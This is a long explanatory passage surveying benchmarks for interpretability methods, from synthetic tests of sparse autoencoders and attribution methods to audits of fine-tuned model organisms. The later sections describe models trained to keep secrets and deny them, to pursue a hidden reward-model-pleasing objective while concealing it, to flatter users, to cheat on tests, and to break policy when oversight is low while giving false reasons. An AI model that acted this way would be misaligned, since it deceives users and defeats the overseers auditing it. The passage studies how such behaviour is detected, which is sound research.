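Suppose a latent fires 120 times, its feature fires 100 times, and they fire together 90 times. Precision is 90 / 120 = 0.75, recall is 90 / 100 = 0.90, and F1 is 0.82. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because most features are rare. For a feature that fires once in 2,000 activations, a latent that never fires would have 99.95% accuracy and zero recall.

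None of these scores is available for a language model, where researchers often report the fraction of variance explained (FVE) instead:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt activation and *x̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. SynthSAEBench also has the planted features, so it can show whether a high FVE means an SAE has found them.

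### Good reconstruction without the right features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five kinds of SAE, which differ mainly in how they choose the active latents:

- Standard L1 SAEs use the penalty on total strength described earlier.
- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a threshold, below which it stays off.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep only the strongest latents across a batch of activations, so that the average number active matches a chosen target.
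- Matryoshka SAEs select latents in the same way, but the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096 must each be able to rebuild the activation on their own.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs choose one latent at a time. They subtract its contribution from the activation, then choose the latent that best fits what remains.

The exact scores below come from the benchmark's documentation, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*. They are averages over five training runs, with 25 latents active on average, and the architectures are in order of reconstruction quality. Of the roughly 34 features active at a time, about 25 are among the 4,096 most frequent.

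| Architecture | FVE | MCC | Uniqueness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| JumpReLU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Standard L1 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

A team that chose its SAE by FVE would pick Matching Pursuit, whose latents have the lowest F1 of the five architectures. Matryoshka scores best on every measure of recovery but ranks fourth in reconstruction. The architectures differ by at most 0.07 in FVE but by as much as 0.43 in F1.

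To find out why Matching Pursuit does so badly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As the overlap increased, FVE fell for the other architectures but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that this kind of SAE uses chance overlaps between features to improve its reconstruction. At each step it can choose any latent that fits the remaining error, whether or not the corresponding feature is active.

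Matryoshka SAEs probably benefit from the hierarchy. Their first 128 latents have to reconstruct the input without the more specific latents further down the list, so a dog latent among them has to fire for poodles too. The benchmark might also suit this architecture by accident, since the smallest Matryoshka group has 128 latents and there are 128 trees. In another version, parents had two children each and the trees went down six levels. Matryoshka SAEs still led on MCC and F1, but this version also had 128 trees, so it doesn't rule out an accidental match.

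Matryoshka's lead also depends on how many latents are active. With 20 instead of 25, BatchTopK and JumpReLU both improve to an F1 of 0.82, against 0.86 for Matryoshka, and BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC than Matryoshka (0.753 against 0.746). Decode Research attributes the improvement at 20 to absorption. An SAE that uses one latent for "dog" and "poodle" together needs fewer active latents than there are active features, and if it has to use 25, some will probably fire wrongly. More generally, allowing more latents to fire raises recall and lowers precision.

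These results left a lot of room for improvement. The researchers also used the correct answers to train a simple classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, and these classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information to tell when these features are active, but the SAEs failed to extract it without the answers.

### A different recipe and a different winner

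Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found much the same ranking when they varied the correlations and frequencies. A larger change to how the data is generated produces a different ranking. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy or correlations. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set the target number of active latents to 20, the true average. The SAEs therefore had the right size and sparsity, which nobody could ensure for SAEs trained on a language model.

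When every feature was equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. It keeps exactly 20 latents for each activation, whereas BatchTopK only has to average 20 per activation across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule leaves less room for solutions that fit the data without using the planted features.

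In a more realistic version where features occurred with unequal frequencies, all four architectures had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

Matryoshka went from the best architecture on one benchmark to one of the three that failed on the other. The features in that other benchmark had no hierarchy, so Matryoshka had less to gain from its nested groups. They were also much closer together, since a typical feature has a cosine of over 0.35 with its nearest neighbour, more than twice the figure in SynthSAEBench. The rarest features fired about three times in a million activations, compared with once in 2,000 in SynthSAEBench. Neither benchmark can settle which architecture is best for a language model, because nobody knows which benchmark's activations are more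 like a real model's. But in both, SAEs with a respectable FVE missed many of the features, so a dashboard's operators can't use FVE alone to show that its latents match real features.

### Linear features and the best case

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark "a best-case scenario for SAEs". The equation that generates the activations has the same form as the one an SAE uses to reconstruct them, so the SAE's main assumption is true by construction. Passing the benchmark is therefore a minimum requirement, and failing is stronger evidence against an architecture than passing is for it. Decode Research writes that if an architecture can't recover features here, "there's little reason to expect it to work on a real model".

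One objection to the benchmark is that features in a language model may not be single directions. For example, the days of the week repeat in a cycle, so a model might arrange them in a circle, which needs two dimensions. No single latent would then be the right answer, and there would be no single true direction for the MCC to compare a latent with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list the possibility that some features are not linear among the benchmark's limitations, along with "unknown unknowns" that they may have failed to include.

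The objection is much stronger against a good score than against a bad one. When SAEs do badly on language models, a common defence is that the features aren't exactly linear. This defence can't explain the failures on SynthSAEBench, where all the features are linear. But an SAE that recovered every planted direction might still be no use for features arranged in circles. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add other kinds of features, although they expect scoring them to be difficult.

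The benchmark is a best case only in its linearity, and in some ways it may be harder than a large language model. Overlap between random directions depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. The researchers calculate that even 10 trillion features would have an average nearest-neighbour cosine below 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. They consider 0.15 reasonable because they would expect about the same from a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, which has roughly 2,000 dimensions. An SAE that fails on the benchmark because of overlap might do better on a larger model.

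The small dictionary also makes a perfect MCC unlikely. In the discussion of a follow-up experiment, *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin reports supplying 4,096 latents with the true firings and training only their directions. The MCC was only about 0.87, so Matryoshka's 0.79 was closer to what is achievable than it looks.

The follow-up also shows how quickly a score on a known benchmark can improve. Chanin asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench and left it running overnight. By morning it had raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached an F1 of 0.97 and an MCC of 0.84. Claude found one of the improvements in a 2010 paper, whose algorithm refines the choice of active latents over several steps. Bussmann, who led the work that introduced Matryoshka SAEs, had done the same experiment two weeks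 earlier and reached an F1 of 0.989. The SAE in that experiment switches off any active latent whose removal would not make the reconstruction worse.

These SAEs match or beat the F1 scores of the classifiers trained on the correct answers, so those scores are not an upper limit. This may be because each classifier detects its feature separately, while a method with several steps can take other active features into account.

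It is much less clear that the new SAEs are better for language models. The refinement method seemed to break on a language model at the setting that worked on the benchmark, and at weaker settings Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. The noise comes partly from the metrics available for language models. Chanin later checked some of these metrics against SynthSAEBench and found them unreliable (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). Even on the synthetic data, more than three refinement steps raised FVE but made the latents follow the planted features less closely.

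Chanin suspects that Claude overfitted its methods to one synthetic model, since it used that model both to choose the methods and to score them. As a next step, Chanin proposes a set of synthetic models with different properties. Researchers could then develop an SAE on some of them and test it on others, which would at least show whether a high F1 depends on the properties of one particular synthetic model.

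## Testing explanations of networks whose computation is known

SynthSAEBench generates its activations from an equation, so no network uses them. These activations can show whether an SAE finds the right features, but not whether a circuit diagram correctly describes what a network does with its features. To test that, researchers need a network whose computation they know. Some plant a signal in the training data and let a network learn it. Others set the weights by hand, or train a network to carry out a procedure they have chosen.

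### A signal planted in the data

Researchers have mostly used planted signals to test attribution methods, which score each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it mattered to the network's output. BAM, which Yang and Kim introduced in 2019, pastes objects into photographs of scenes, then trains one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. An attribution method should give the object's pixels higher scores in the network that classifies objects, but BAM doesn't specify how high the scores should be.

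Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated images in which they knew every relevant pixel. Each image is 64 pixels wide and 64 high, and contains a T or an L made of four squares, or both, mixed into a background. A network has to sort the images into two classes, in one of four versions of the problem:

- **Linear:** a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
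- **Multiplicative:** the same shapes in the same places, but multiplied with the background.
- **Moving:** a T or an L anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations.
- **XOR:** both shapes in every image, each added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign, so no single pixel gives it away.

The background is random noise, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels are similar, or a photograph. There are twelve datasets of 40,000 images each. Clark and colleagues trained up to three kinds of network on each dataset, required an average test accuracy of at least 80%, and applied sixteen popular attribution methods.

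They scored the results in two ways. If the shapes cover *k* pixels, precision is the share of the *k* highest-scoring pixels that lie on the shapes. With 500 pixels on the shapes and 350 of the top 500 in the right place, precision is 350 / 500 = 0.70. The other score uses the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to move the importance from where the method put it to where it belongs:

score = 1 − distance / greatest possible distance

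The greatest distance between two pixels is about 89, so if the importance has to travel 20 pixels on average, the score is 1 − 20 / 89 = 0.78. This score penalizes near misses less than precision does, but a fairly poor explanation can also score high, so baselines are essential. Clark and colleagues used four that ignore the network: random numbers, the image itself, and two edge-detection filters.

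The popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random numbers or edge detection. On the moving and XOR problems with smoothed noise, an edge detector called the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them. The networks classified 99.5 to 100% of those test images correctly, so poor learning can't be the reason. The task was easy for the filter because the shapes have much sharper edges than the smoothed background. But smoothing the noise also made most attribution methods less accurate than with ordinary noise. The explanations also differed a lot between networks that solved the same problem.

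### Ground truth about the data or about the network

Clark and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to suppressor variables, which are inputs that say nothing about the class but help a network remove noise. For example, a pixel on the shape might have the value *s* + *b*, where *s* is the signal and *b* is the background, while a pixel just outside the shape has the value *b*. A network can subtract one from the other:

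(*s* + *b*) − *b* = *s*

This network relies on the outside pixel, so a method that highlights that pixel describes the computation correctly, but XAI-TRIS counts the highlight as an error. Clark and colleagues chose this rule because people who see a highlighted pixel tend to assume it is related to the outcome. A doctor could draw a false conclusion about a disease from a pixel that only helps correct the brightness of a scan.

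The planted shape is therefore ground truth about the data, but the network may solve the task another way, for instance by using only one corner of the L. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and designed both scores to penalise omissions less than false highlights.

A network may also learn a shortcut that has little to do with the planted signal. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trained image classifiers on pictures of shapes and dinosaurs placed on textured backgrounds. For classifiers trained on balanced images, where every object appeared equally often on every background, three attribution methods put 94 to 96% of the importance on the object. For classifiers trained on unbalanced images, where certain objects tended to appear on certain backgrounds, the figure was 50 to 53%. The second set of classifiers was more accurate (93% against 86%) because it had learned to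 use the background. A test that counted only the object as the right answer would have penalized the methods for detecting that use of the background.

The same problem arises with text. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) introduced GECO, a dataset of 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of classic books, each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". A version of BERT, an older language model from Google, classifies each sentence by gender. Only the altered words distinguish the classes, so they are the ground truth. The benchmark scores each explanation method by mass accuracy, the share of the total importance that the method assigns to those words. If a method gives "she" 0.5, "her" 0.2 and "heart" 0.3, its mass accuracy is 0.7.

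When only the words for the sentence's subject changed, most methods scored below 0.25. For BERT, none matched a baseline that doesn't use the network and scores each word by its correlation with the class. Scores improved when Wilming and colleagues retrained BERT's embeddings, the first stage of the network, which turns words into lists of numbers. With all gendered words altered, this retraining raised BERT's accuracy only from 98.7% to 99.8%, so better classification probably explains little of the improvement in scores. Wilming and colleagues think BERT's original training left it with gender stereotypes. If BERT still associates kitchens with women, a method that highlights "kitchen" may be correctly identifying a bias in the network. The score alone can't distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of a biased network.

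Testers can reduce this uncertainty by checking whether the network uses the signal before they score any explanations:

1. **Remove the other routes.** If the designer draws the classes at random and nothing except the signal depends on them, any accuracy above chance must come from the signal. XAI-TRIS meets this condition.
2. **Change only the signal.** The answer should change with it. GECO makes this easy, because the versions of a sentence are otherwise identical.
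3. **Change everything else.** The answer should stay the same. A classifier that had learned to use the background would fail here.

These checks can establish that the signal determines the answer, but not how the network computes the answer from the signal. The network that subtracts the background would pass all three checks, yet an explanation that highlighted the outside pixel would still describe that network correctly.

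### Weights set by hand

A researcher who chooses a network's weights knows every step of its computation. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, the kind of network behind language models. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these parts.

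One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter *x*. Given *x a x b*, it returns 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. An MLP first writes a 1 for each *x* and a 0 for every other token, and an attention head in the next layer averages these numbers over the tokens so far. An explanation is correct if it identifies these two components and describes what each does.

Tracr's networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of these networks' weights and activations are zero, and that the networks have no superposition. A method could do well on them because the unused parts are easy to rule out.

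XAI-Units applies the same idea to attribution methods. Lee and colleagues built small networks that each show one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one function in a program. They work out the correct attributions by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, and seeing how the output changes. On a network that adds up weighted inputs, every method was almost perfect. On a network for which an input of zero is meaningful, as a heart rate of zero would be, InputXGradient had a mean squared error of 11.9, while the other methods had errors at or near zero. InputXGradient multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it, so an input of zero always receives a score of zero.

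Another of these networks revealed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. Some of the network's inputs cannot affect its answer, so an attribution method should attribute nothing to them. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a popular attribution method, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied at the wrong point, and moving the step reduced the error to zero. On trained networks for the same task, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a test on those networks alone would have missed the fault.

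Hand-built networks can also exaggerate an explanation method's weakness. When one input cancelled another, DeepLIFT's error was 0.175 on the hand-built networks but 0.061 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over several neurons, whereas the hand-built version concentrates it where DeepLIFT and similar methods miss it.

### A network trained to follow a chosen circuit

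Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known circuits but realistic weights, so they assigned each step of a Tracr program to a component of a new, untrained transformer. They then trained the transformer with interchange interventions, which run a network on one input but replace a component's activation with the one it would have on another input.

In the program that counts *x*, the two inputs could be *a b* and *x b*. The answer at the second token of *a b* is normally 0. If the marks for *x* come from *x b* instead, they are 1 and 0, and the answer becomes 1/2. Training penalises the transformer whenever the same swap in the assigned component gives a different answer from the program's.

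This isn't enough on its own, because components without an assigned step can still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues found this in networks they trained by swapping only the assigned components. Their stricter method also swaps the unassigned components and penalises any change in the answer. They trained each of their sixteen main networks until it passed both kinds of check on all the validation data. InterpBench now has 86 networks.

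Even this ground truth is imperfect. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components in the circuit had an effect, but when they used zeros instead, components outside the circuit did too. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider replacing activations with zeros unreliable because it puts a network in a state it would never normally reach.

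InterpBench scores a method by having it rank the connections between components by importance. The score (AUROC) is the chance that a random connection in the circuit ranks above a random connection outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. If two connections are in the circuit and three are outside it, there are six pairs to compare, so a method that ranks five of them correctly scores 5/6, or about 0.83.

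ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Earlier researchers had found little difference between the two on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Plain attribution patching, a faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did poorly, but a refined version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The strict training had left the networks with very small gradients, so the poor result for plain attribution patching may be due more to InterpBench than to the method.

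### Describing what a component does

A method can find every component of a circuit without explaining what any of them does. Schwettmann and colleagues created FIND (2023) to test descriptions. An automated interpreter, usually a language model, chooses inputs to a hidden function, sees the outputs and writes a description, which evaluators compare with the function the designers wrote. For example, a function might return 3*x* + 2 except between 5 and 6, where it returns 0. An interpreter that tried only whole numbers would not find the exception. Schwettmann and colleagues found that language models tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details like this one.

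FIND tests an interpreter's ability to experiment and describe, but not its ability to read a network's internals. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested both abilities with 84 InterpBench circuits. They told agents which components were in each circuit, and the agents ran experiments to find out what each one did. For each of 163 components, an agent had to choose one of five roles and write a description.

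The best agent chose the right role 79% of the time, compared with 44% (72 of 163) for always choosing the most common role. The written descriptions were much worse, with a best average score of 0.59. Two language models rated each description 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly right) or 1 (right), and the lower rating counted. One agent correctly described the whole circuit's purpose in 83% of cases, but the agents also saw example inputs and outputs, so they could sometimes have guessed the purpose without looking inside the circuit. A dashboard could likewise show a good summary above a circuit diagram whose parts are wrongly labelled.

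### Real models and hypothetical variables

The language models that people use have no planted circuit, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a hypothesis about how a model might solve a task. For two-digit addition, one hypothesis is that the model carries a one when needed. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry, but 30 + 47 does not. Under this hypothesis, replacing the carry value in the first sum with the one from the second would change the answer from 42 to 32.

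A method under test has to find the part of the model's activations that holds the carry. The tester copies that part from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25 and sees whether the model answers 32. Accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. The following percentages are for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, averaged over its layers:

| What the method swaps | Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Country of a city | Carried one |
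|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to make the swaps work (DAS) | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected entries of the activation | 66 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected SAE latents | 58 | 50 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 46 | 47 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) had an advantage because it learned its directions from the hypothesis. The more important result for dashboards is that SAE latents did no better than the raw entries of the activation, and did worse in this table. This suggests that latents don't reliably isolate these particular variables, though it doesn't make every latent label wrong.

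A low score can mean either that the method failed or that the model has no such variable. Results for the carried one in addition problems were at chance on Gemma 2 2B, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may add without carrying. A high score can also mislead. In a later competition on the same benchmark, one team let its method combine activation entries in non-linear ways, and accuracy on the variable for a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. But Arad, Belinkov and colleagues warn in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that a flexible enough method can appear to find a variable that the model doesn't have, because the method learns to compute it.

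MIB also tests methods that look for circuits. It keeps the components in a proposed circuit, replaces the rest with their activations from a different input, and measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer:

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is the strength of the preference, and "empty" means that everything has been replaced. With preferences of 4 for the model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the proposed circuit, *f* is 0.75. *f* can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. MIB therefore reports two scores, each calculated over circuits of many sizes. CPR increases with *f*, so higher is better, while CMD measures how far *f* is from 1 in either direction, so lower is better.

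EAP-IG did best overall. On a task of working out which of two people received something, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a network with a known circuit, and the ranking changed. Measuring the exact effect of each connection gave the best CMD on GPT-2 small, but on the known circuit its AUROC was only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings. They suggest that this method did poorly because it was too slow to run on enough examples.

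More recent results depend heavily on the choice of score. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that its new method (unrelated to Matryoshka SAEs) ranked first on MIB's leaderboard. A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared that method with another new one on twelve combinations of model and task. The sum of 1 − CMD, which would be 12 for perfect circuits, was 9.1 for the newer method and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits favored the right answer more strongly than the full model did. CMD is therefore the more relevant score for a team that wants to explain what a model does, including its mistakes.

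Both scores may also rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods, using a related score that measures how closely a circuit's probabilities match the model's. In 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts. Replacing everything outside a circuit gives the remaining components unfamiliar inputs, and a circuit can score better because it performs well on those inputs. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, 96 of the wrong rankings reversed.

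The problem can be severe even when the true circuit is known. On one InterpBench network, with zeros as the replacement, the worse circuit scored better in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. The better-scoring circuit matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

### The same output from a different mechanism

Geng and colleagues still judge circuits by their outputs, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example small enough to follow by hand, using transcoders, which researchers use to draw circuit diagrams. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs an activation, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, using as few latents as possible. It therefore replaces part of the network's computation, and its latents are supposed to show how that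 computation works.

The network in the example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It handles each number separately, with two neurons:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly the network's ReLU neurons. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a latent that recognises this list and produces the whole answer at once, although the network has no such mechanism.

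A simplified version with three numbers shows why. The network turns [1, 1, 1] into [1, 1, 1] with three active neurons. A transcoder can produce the same output with one latent that computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and adds the result to all three outputs. For [1, 1, 1], the result is 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is exactly right. The training penalty favours this solution because it uses one latent instead of three. In Olah's experiments, such latents appeared when the data had enough repetition and the penalty was strong enough.

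The difference between the network and the transcoder appears when an input changes slightly. If the first number in [1, 1, 1] falls to 0.9, the network returns [0.9, 1, 1]. The latent's strength also falls to 0.9, and because no other latent is active, the transcoder returns [0.9, 0.9, 0.9]. Comparing outputs on the training data would probably not reveal this, because nearly all the inputs close to [1, 1, 1] are exact copies of it.

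On a dashboard, the latent would look like evidence that the network had memorised a particular input. An auditor might conclude that a model had seen a test question during training when only the transcoder had memorised it. But auditors can't dismiss every latent that responds to one input, because sometimes the model has memorised that input and the latent is correct.

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the outputs respond to small changes. The Jacobian *J* of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input does. For the absolute-value network, each input affects only its own output, while the memorising latent makes each of the three inputs affect all three outputs. Olah added a penalty to the transcoder's training for differences between the two tables:

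average of ‖*J*(network)*v* − *J*(transcoder)*v*‖²

Each *v* is a random direction in which to change the input. Using random directions takes much less computation than calculating the full tables. The penalty removed the memorising latent, though it left some of the others slightly distorted.

Olah describes these results as very preliminary, and they come from a toy network. A transcoder might learn to satisfy the penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active. In a real model, superposition would also add small effects to the Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out, so the explanation should not match the Jacobian perfectly. But a transcoder usually replaces only one layer at a time and has to match the real activations after each layer, which limits how much its mechanism can differ from the model's. Nobody has shown how often transcoders for language models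 go wrong in this way. Someone can test a particular diagram by using it to predict the effect of a change that the transcoder never saw in training, then making that change in the original model.

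## Testing on language models trained to follow a known rule or keep a secret

InterpBench's circuits are known, but its networks are small and each does only one task. To test explanations of a full language model, researchers can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) to have a single known rule, secret or objective. They call the result a model organism. After confirming that the model learned what they planted, they give an investigator, usually another language model, the explanations that a dashboard would show, and score how well it identifies what was planted. They compare this score with a black-box baseline, the score an investigator gets using only the model's inputs and outputs.

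### Planting a secret and checking that it took

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- **Secret word:** the model gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never states it.
- **User's gender:** the model gives advice that fits a user of one gender, but denies knowing the user's gender.
- **Hidden instruction:** the prompt contains an instruction in Base64, a simple code. The model follows the instruction but won't reveal it.

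The secret word doesn't appear in any of the 300 training conversations, so the model has to work it out from the hints it learns to give. Training on so little data, all of one kind, can leave traces in the activations that make a secret unrealistically easy to find, so Cywiński and colleagues added at least ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

To confirm that a model had learned its word, the researchers asked it for hints about a word of its choice and checked whether it chose the planted one. The original model scored near zero or at chance on such tests. The fine-tuned models scored about as well as the original model did when the prompt revealed the secret.

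A tester should also check that the behaviour appears only where it should. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. On unrelated prompts, the models showed their quirks only 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also gave samples of the models' ordinary output to an investigator that didn't know the quirk. The investigator often identified the quirk in one group of submarine models, so the researchers left that group out of their main results. A tool that found the quirk in those models might only have repeated what was plain from the output.

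In the secret-keeping tests, the investigator was a language model smaller than the one under study. The most effective technique was prefilling, which forces the model under study to begin its reply with words like "My secret is:" and lets it continue. This requires some control over the model's output but no access to its internals. SAEs and the logit lens also helped, but less. The logit lens multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the model's output matrix to see which words the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

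The activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained did better than these earlier interpretability methods. They named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method, and identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They also matched or beat the best black-box technique on two of the three kinds of secret. But their answers about the secret word were still wrong 79% of the time, too often for a user to rely on a single answer.

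### Audits for hidden objectives

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, which is closer to what auditors fear than a single fact such as a secret word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its objective was to please reward models, which score answers during training, even where their preferences were mistaken. The model first trained on documents about a fictional study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

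Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams of people who didn't know the objective, and three found it. Human teams can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so later studies have mostly used AI agents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents different sets of tools and counted a report as a success only if it established that the model had learned about reward models' biases. Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. Both tools were trained only on general text, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained some information about the fictional study. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of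 the individual biases.

The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so someone reading a dashboard for that layer would have seen the biases without the objective that explained them.

Comparing tools takes more than one objective in one model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned from conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. They confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

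An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model sixteen times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had a helper model write the openings of many different texts for the model under study to continue without the usual chat format. Prefilling with a helper model reached 51.6%.

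None of the interpretability tools did as well overall. On the models that were easiest to audit, the average success rate with these tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

A tool can look more useful than it is when it is compared only with a weak baseline. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone found the behaviour in one run of sixteen, and adding an SAE raised this to eight. Prefilling with a helper model, the best black-box method, found it in fifteen.

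Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE's labels mentioned competitive programming, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap", the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it. A test that scores only the final answer can't show whether a mistake came from the explanation or from the agent's use of it.

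The tools also weren't compared on the same prompts. The helper models generated fresh prompts, while the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle covered a fixed set of 50 general ones. AuditBench therefore shows which tools, as built, helped this agent most, but not how much information the model's internals add to the same inputs and outputs.

### Predicting decisions from the same examples

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to answer that question. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each input has ten named fields, and each model follows its own decision tree based on one to four of them. For example, a model might break the policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The researchers kept only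 models that followed their tree on more than 95% of validation examples.

The models also differed in what they were trained to reveal about their rules. A third learned to give a faithful reason after each decision, another third learned to give a false reason based on fields that the rule doesn't use, and the rest learned to give no reason.

For each model, the investigator gets ten inputs with the model's decisions and has to predict its decisions on 90 others. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it. The ten examples stay the same in every comparison, and only the extra information changes.

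Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much that information can help. Let *D* be the ten examples, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. For the best possible investigator,

gain in accuracy from *W* ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *I* is the information that *W* provides about the decision beyond what the investigator already has. If *I* is 0.02 (in natural units), the gain can't exceed √0.01 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. If the investigator can already work out every decision from the model's own explanation, *I* is zero and no tool can help. A model that will explain its own decisions is therefore a poor choice for testing interpretability tools.

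The table gives the percentage of decisions that each method predicted correctly, averaged over the three kinds of decision. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either side, so the smallest differences mean little.

| Extra information | No reasons | Faithful reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP (refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
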